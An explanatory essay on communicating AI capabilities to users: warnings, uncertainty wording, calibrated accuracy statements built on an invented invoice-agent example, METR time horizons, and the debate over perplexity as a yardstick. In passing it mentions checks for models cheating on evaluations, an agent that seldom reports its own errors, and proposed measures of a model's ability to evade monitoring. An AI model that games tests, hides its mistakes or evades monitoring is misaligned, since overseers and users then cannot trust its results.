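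In that experiment, all groups did about equally well when the AI system was right, so the messages apparently didn't make participants reject good advice. But the samples were easy enough for most people to classify alone. On a harder task, a warned user may doubt correct answers as much as wrong ones. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier study in which Kim and Song gave people AI recommendations for a desert survival puzzle. People accepted fewer recommendations if they had read that the AI was 80% accurate, or that it had a 20% error rate, than if they had read nothing about its accuracy.

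A warning that makes users distrust all of a model's answers can leave them with fewer right ones. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. When the user rejects a wrong answer, they find the right one half the time, but when they reject a right answer, they always end up with a wrong one. The user finishes with 73 right answers. If a warning lowers acceptance to 70% for both right and wrong answers, the total falls to 59. If it lowers acceptance of wrong answers to 50% and acceptance of right answers stays at 90%, the total rises to 77.

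### How answers express uncertainty

A model could help users make that distinction by expressing doubt only about answers it has likely got wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested this with 301 people and three language models (GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini). These models are now old, so the effect sizes may not apply to current ones.

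The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants saw a question and the model's explanation of its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers then grouped answers by level of confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

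They also measured discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 | 14.1 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 26.4 | 29.1 | 16.5 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 15.0 | 22.5 | 11.1 |
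| Discrimination, model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Discrimination, people reading ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| Discrimination, people reading matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated how often the models were right and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Some of the overestimation may have arisen because the researchers included more questions on which the models had low confidence than a random sample would contain. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident in it. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

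In another set of experiments, the researchers edited the explanations to begin with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence. People were least confident in the answers with "I am not sure" and most confident in those with "I am sure". A model that put "I am not sure" before every answer would therefore probably lower trust in both its right and wrong answers.

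Longer explanations also made people more confident but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

To estimate the effect of matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to fit the model's confidence. Both calibration and discrimination improved for all three models, so people's judgments became more accurate, not just lower. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" to give good results on the same data, so the improvement might be somewhat smaller in a new test. For GPT-3.5, the average result across all the cut-offs they tried was still better than with ordinary explanations.

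Matched wording improved participants' judgments but not the accuracy of the answers they gave to the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to improve on the model. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the user can look it up, ask an expert or leave the question open.

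### What to tell new users

Designers and teachers can give new users a success rate, a warning, examples of failures, or a short practice session with feedback. These methods take different amounts of time and correct different errors.

An accuracy rate is quick to read, and the speed-dating experiments show that people use it. It is most useful when it comes from tasks like the user's own and reports serious and minor errors separately. Stating the failures as well as the successes, as in "right on 16 of 20, wrong on 4", takes almost no extra effort, though there is little evidence that this wording helps. Users also can't tell from a rate which answers to check.

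When nobody has measured how often a model is wrong, a specific warning is still an option. A warning such as "this model often miscounts items in long lists" shows users which answers to check. "AI can make mistakes" applies to every answer, so it gives no reason to check one more than another. The tissue experiments didn't test a specific warning, but one would give people the information that the general warning left out.

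Worked examples of failures show users what the errors look like. A teacher might show a fluent paragraph with an invented reference and explain how to check it. This is especially useful when the errors don't match people's sense of which tasks are hard. But a few strange failures can lower people's opinion of the whole system, as Dewey's did. It is better to mix failures with ordinary successes and give the overall error rate, so that users don't mistake the examples for a random sample.

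Practice with feedback has the best support. Feedback reduced the influence of the stated accuracy in the speed-dating experiments and corrected much of people's overestimation in the trivia experiment. The experiment with GPT-4.5 showed that users need to see the correct answers. The main drawbacks are the time practice takes and the small sample.

A teacher could run a half-hour session in which students read 20 of the model's answers in random order, write down the chance that each is right, and see the correct answer after each one. At the end, they compare their average confidence for the right answers with that for the wrong ones. If a student's average confidence is 85% for the right answers and 82% for the wrong ones, telling them to trust the model less would lower both figures without helping them tell right answers from wrong. They would gain more from learning how to check an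 answer.

The best choice also depends on how long people will use the system. Someone who asks a museum's chatbot one question won't sit through a practice session, so the museum should give a rate and express doubt beside the answers most likely to be wrong. A class that will use a model all term has time for the half-hour session. For a product that needs to attract users, Khadpe and colleagues suggest starting with a description that implies competence and lowering expectations soon after the conversation begins. That could avoid some of the drawbacks of a modest description, but the initial description still has to be true.

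## Writing a calibrated statement of what a model can do

An accuracy rate or warning for new users must be based on someone's statement of what the model can do. That statement is calibrated if the model succeeds at about the stated rates when it does more of the same work.

Suppose a software company launches an agent with the claim "Our agent handles your invoices with human-level accuracy." (This example and all its figures are invented.) In the company's own test, the agent correctly entered 164 of 200 invoices into an accounting program (82%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 76% to 87%). It got 141 of 150 standard invoices right (94%), but only 23 of 50 unusual ones (46%). A bookkeeper who read only the launch claim couldn't tell how many of next month's invoices would need correcting, or which ones.

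### What to include

| Part | Invoice example | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Set of tasks | Entering a supplier's invoice with the right amount, tax code and account | Assuming success at related work, such as chasing late payments |
| Sampling | 200 invoices drawn at random from two months of one wholesaler's post | Mistaking selected examples for typical ones |
| Attempts | One per invoice | Mistaking the best of several tries for an ordinary result |
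| Success rate | 82% (76% to 87%) | Treating a sample as an exact measurement |
| Results by kind | Standard 94% (89% to 97%), unusual 46% (33% to 60%) | Trusting an average on work the agent does badly |
| Typical failures | Ignored a credit note in 17 of the 36 failures; flagged only 5 of the 36 as doubtful | Checking the wrong things, or waiting for the agent to report its mistakes |
| Human comparison | Clerks working alone got 148 of the 150 standard and 43 of the 50 unusual invoices right | Accepting "human-level" without a measurement |
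| Version and settings | Exact model name, extended reasoning on, access to the supplier list | Judging a different model or setup |
| Cost | $0.40 per invoice, plus a clerk's time for checking | Overlooking the expense behind a good result |
| Date | Tested 9 November 2026, expires 9 February 2027 | Treating an old result as current |

The results by kind are the most useful part, because unusual invoices made up a quarter of the sample but 27 of the 36 failures. Other firms can also use these results to estimate their own success rate. If half of a firm's invoices are unusual, it should expect a rate of about 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 46%, or 70%. The wholesaler's rate would also fall if staff gave the agent mostly unusual invoices, since success in use depends on which tasks people choose.

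The statement has to mention that all 200 invoices came from one wholesaler, because another firm's suppliers may lay out theirs differently and the intervals don't allow for that.

### The launch claim, rewritten

An honest version of the claim could still be short:

> In November 2026 we tested our agent on 200 randomly chosen invoices from one wholesaler. It correctly entered 94% of standard invoices and 46% of invoices with a credit note, a foreign currency or several purchase orders. Clerks correctly entered 99% of the standard invoices and 86% of the others. The agent rarely flags its own mistakes, so we recommend giving the non-standard invoices to a person.

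This statement is less impressive than the original, but a buyer can act on it. A firm with the same mix of invoices and 1,000 a month would get about 180 wrong entries if the agent did everything. If clerks took the 250 unusual invoices, there would be about 80 wrong entries, 45 from the agent and 35 from the clerks. If clerks did all the work, there would be about 45. The firm can decide whether avoiding the manual entry of 750 invoices a month is worth 35 extra errors.

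The rewritten version also defines "unusual" by features readers can see on the invoice. If the company had sorted the invoices into "easy" and "hard" after the test, based on how the agent did, the rates would have differed even more, but nobody could have used them to predict the next result.

### Testing the statement on readers

The company can test its statement by having people use it to forecast whether the agent will be right. It sets aside some invoices that the agent has processed but that were not used to write the statement, and randomly assigns readers to see either the launch claim or the rewritten version. Readers then see each invoice without the agent's entry and estimate the chance that the agent got it right.

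The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. A reader who forecasts 94% adds 0.06², or 0.0036, to the sum if the agent succeeds and 0.94², or 0.8836, if it fails. Readers get the best expected score by writing down what they believe, so they gain nothing by exaggerating their confidence.

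If the agent's success rates are the same on the held-out invoices, readers can expect these scores:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% for every invoice | 0.250 |
| 100% for every invoice | 0.180 |
| 82% for every invoice | 0.148 |
| 94% for standard, 46% for unusual | 0.104 |
| The same two rates, but with a fifth of each kind mistaken for the other | 0.150 |

A perfectly calibrated statement can still leave out most of what a user needs. The third and fourth readers are both calibrated, since the agent succeeds 82% of the time when the third says 82%, and each of the fourth reader's two rates also matches how often the agent succeeds. The fourth reader scores better because their forecasts also separate likely successes from likely failures. The improvement of about 0.043 equals the variance of those forecasts, 0.75 × (0.94 − 0.82)² + 0.25 × (0.46 − 0.82)².

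The last row shows that someone who sorts a fifth of the invoices wrongly does slightly worse than someone who ignores the categories and says 82% every time. If the company sees this result, it should rewrite its definition of an unusual invoice.

The test needs many invoices. With 30 standard and 10 unusual ones, the fourth reader would score worse than the third about 8% of the time by chance. With 200 held-out invoices, that would be very unlikely.

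### Model cards, system cards and indexes

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents to accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and how well it performs under various conditions. AI companies now publish system cards for major releases. These cards often run to more than a hundred pages and cover safety tests as well as capability. A lay reader can learn from a system card which version the company tested and what kinds of failure it found, but usually not how often the model would succeed at the reader's own work, because most capability results come from standard benchmarks.

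Those benchmarks also become less informative as models approach the maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing would earn 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU results. A reader who compared 88.7% for one model with 90.2% for the next might have concluded that progress had nearly stopped, when the scores were just close to the test's ceiling.

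An index combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index of that name, reports that Anthropic used a version of the index in evaluating its Claude Mythos Preview model. The method, item response theory, estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models that haven't all been run on the same benchmarks.

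Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38. A lay reader can use such scores to rank models roughly if the gaps between them are large. A model that scored 153 might well be as good as Gemini 3 Pro.

But the reader can't tell from a score of 153.99 whether Gemini 3 Pro could process an invoice. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so a score of 150 doesn't mean a model is 50% more capable than one that scores 100. As with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, the reader also has to know which scale a number is on. Epoch AI uses different units in another description of its framework, where it says the leading models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

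### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's capability in human working time. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the length of task, in human time, that each model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model at the time, this was about 110 minutes.

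METR's main method fits a curve to each model's results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, α reflects the model's overall strength, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p = 0.5, and the 80% horizon is the t at which p = 0.8.

A model's 50% horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, can be much longer than its 80% horizon. If the first is five hours and the second is one hour, the same curve of success against task length implies 95% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. A headline that gives only the 50% figure will mislead anyone who needs reliable work.

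METR (2026) warns against reading too much into the 80% figure as well. The curve has only two parameters, so if a model gets better at very hard tasks, its estimated 80% horizon can fall. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours, though people often assume it means the model can work alone for that long. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The person in this comparison is new to the project, like a freelancer, because an experienced employee would already know the code and finish sooner.

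A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks that are all about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help with only about a third of the tasks, and a user can't tell from the horizon alone which third a new task belongs to.

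The figure applies mainly to software, machine learning and computer security. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. It also says that a horizon of a given length does not mean all shorter tasks can be delegated to the model, because some work needs a success rate of 98% or more.

The measurements are also rough. In January 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One reason is the shortage of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the leading models' horizons fell in 2025.

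Equal steps on the time-horizon scale also don't represent equal improvements. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their curves also predicted success on held-out tasks better, on scoring rules including the Brier score.

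METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, on the new set, models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The same models did much worse on the update's tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A reader who saw only "a working week" would probably expect the model to handle a week of any kind of work.

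Performance in real offices may differ even more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about work at their own companies. At 80% success, his benchmark estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

Those ratios are shaky, because Naam converted scores on a capability index into horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements. He also acknowledges that some of the companies' real tasks may have been impossible. If more than a fifth of them can't be done as requested, no model can reach 80% success. But ratios above 30 would still be hard to explain away completely, and METR itself says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A time horizon is best read as a measure of progress over several years on well-specified software tasks.

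### Predicting success from what a task demands

An average score isn't enough to predict how a model will do on a user's new task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition. A user can't use that figure to estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem, even if they know that the problem is very easy or very hard.

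They instead rate both tasks and models on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of different fields, and understanding what other people believe. A task gets a level from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more on each scale. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding what other people believe and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An AI model assigns these levels by following written rules, which allowed the researchers to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.

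The researchers then tested 15 language models on the questions and drew up an ability profile for each. If a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Averages would hide this, since the model's average level is higher than the task's average demand. Forecasts based on the 18 demands were better than those based only on the text of the question, especially for new kinds of task.

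One scale measures how much work a task contains. If a test asks for ten simple sums and all ten must be correct, models will fail it more often than a test with one sum, even though each sum is just as easy. The invoice example could have a similar problem, because an invoice with 40 lines gives the agent 40 chances to make a mistake. The company should check whether "unusual" invoices are just longer.

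A profile is more useful to a lay reader than an index because it can explain a failure and suggest which other tasks to avoid. But someone still has to rate the new task, and a profile can't show how a model handles demands that its test questions didn't include. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applied a similar approach to jobs. None of its test questions reached level 5 on any scale, and few reached level 4. Every question required some language ability, but 97% required only level 1 or 2. A perfect score on these questions would be poor evidence that a model could negotiate a contract.

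*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) explores predicting a benchmark score from a written description of the task and test conditions, which takes even less work. The predictions are meant to help researchers decide which benchmarks are worth building or running. An invoice company could use them to decide where to test, but would still have to run the test before quoting a rate.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

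In late 2026 two leading AI companies debated whether one number could track the general strength of their models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards, not for guiding customers. But the debate shows that any single number leaves out some of what a model can do.

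A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity on a text of N tokens is

−(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

Researchers also call log-perplexity the loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power. A log-perplexity of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values are better. Developers measure log-perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text.

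The argument for using pretraining loss as a measure is that it has kept working while benchmarks became obsolete. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that falling loss has accompanied gains in reasoning, mathematics and computer security. Pachocki published the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast.

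Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit, gives figures showing that loss can be a misleading guide to capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so ranking the two by loss would have put the weaker model first.

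The gap between loss and ability also shows up over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A person who followed only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. The sudden fall in loss in 2026 is equally hard to translate into tasks, because nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at a given loss.

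Comparing models from different companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to −1,050 for both. If one model splits the passage into 1,500 tokens and the other into 2,000, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.525. The second model looks much better only because it splits the passage into more tokens.

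Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit on development, because companies could make their loss worse without weakening the model, and because a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think companies could game the measure. They suggest that a company could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would have a poor perplexity because it would predict ordinary text badly.

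The two sides disagree less than this may suggest. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses that he himself named, including progress outside pretraining and the gap between perplexity and tests that people can act on. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. For describing what a model can do, Kaplan's main objection is decisive, because users work with the finished model and a number that doesn't reflect the second half of its training can't describe what they will get.

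### Short versions, expiry dates and independent testers

Few people will read ten rows of test conditions before handing an agent their invoices. A short version can appear where they make the decision, with a link to the full version: "Standard invoices: 94% right. Credit notes, foreign currency, several orders: 46%, enter by hand. Tested November 2026." The company can check how much information the short version loses by giving it to a third group of readers in the forecasting test. If they score about 0.104 too, the full version isn't needed for everyday use, though an auditor or a large customer will still want it.

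Shortening the statement to one number is riskier. METR's time-horizon chart reached a large audience because it was simple, but people misread it so often that METR published a list of corrections. Unlike the two rates, "82% accurate" wouldn't help a clerk decide which of the invoice agent's entries to check. The two rates and the instruction should be cut last.

The objection that statements go out of date is serious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The interval around METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all of the test's tasks. By May, METR was warning that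 its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An expiry date limits the harm from an outdated statement, and a fixed test makes the statement cheap to renew. At $0.40 an invoice, rerunning all 200 costs $80, and a computer can check the entries against the correct answers. The company could rerun the test for every new version and update the figures automatically. It should replace some of the invoices each time, since the developers may have adjusted the agent to the old ones. METR's evaluations are far more elaborate, with about 1,000 runs and human checks for cheating, and usually take at least a week or two.

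A company that describes its agent's accuracy carefully may lose customers to a rival that has a worse product but advertises "99% accuracy" after testing it on simple invoices of its own choosing. The best solution is a shared test run by someone who sells neither agent. An accountants' association could collect 200 invoices from its members, keep them private, run every agent on them once and publish each agent's accuracy on each kind of invoice. It could do this with ordinary paid subscriptions, without any company's permission.

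Testers need permission to study unreleased models, and companies can restrict what testers publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that they can't check the reasoning in full. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

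When a vendor quotes an independent test, buyers can ask whether the vendor could veto publication and whether the tester also published results for products that did badly.
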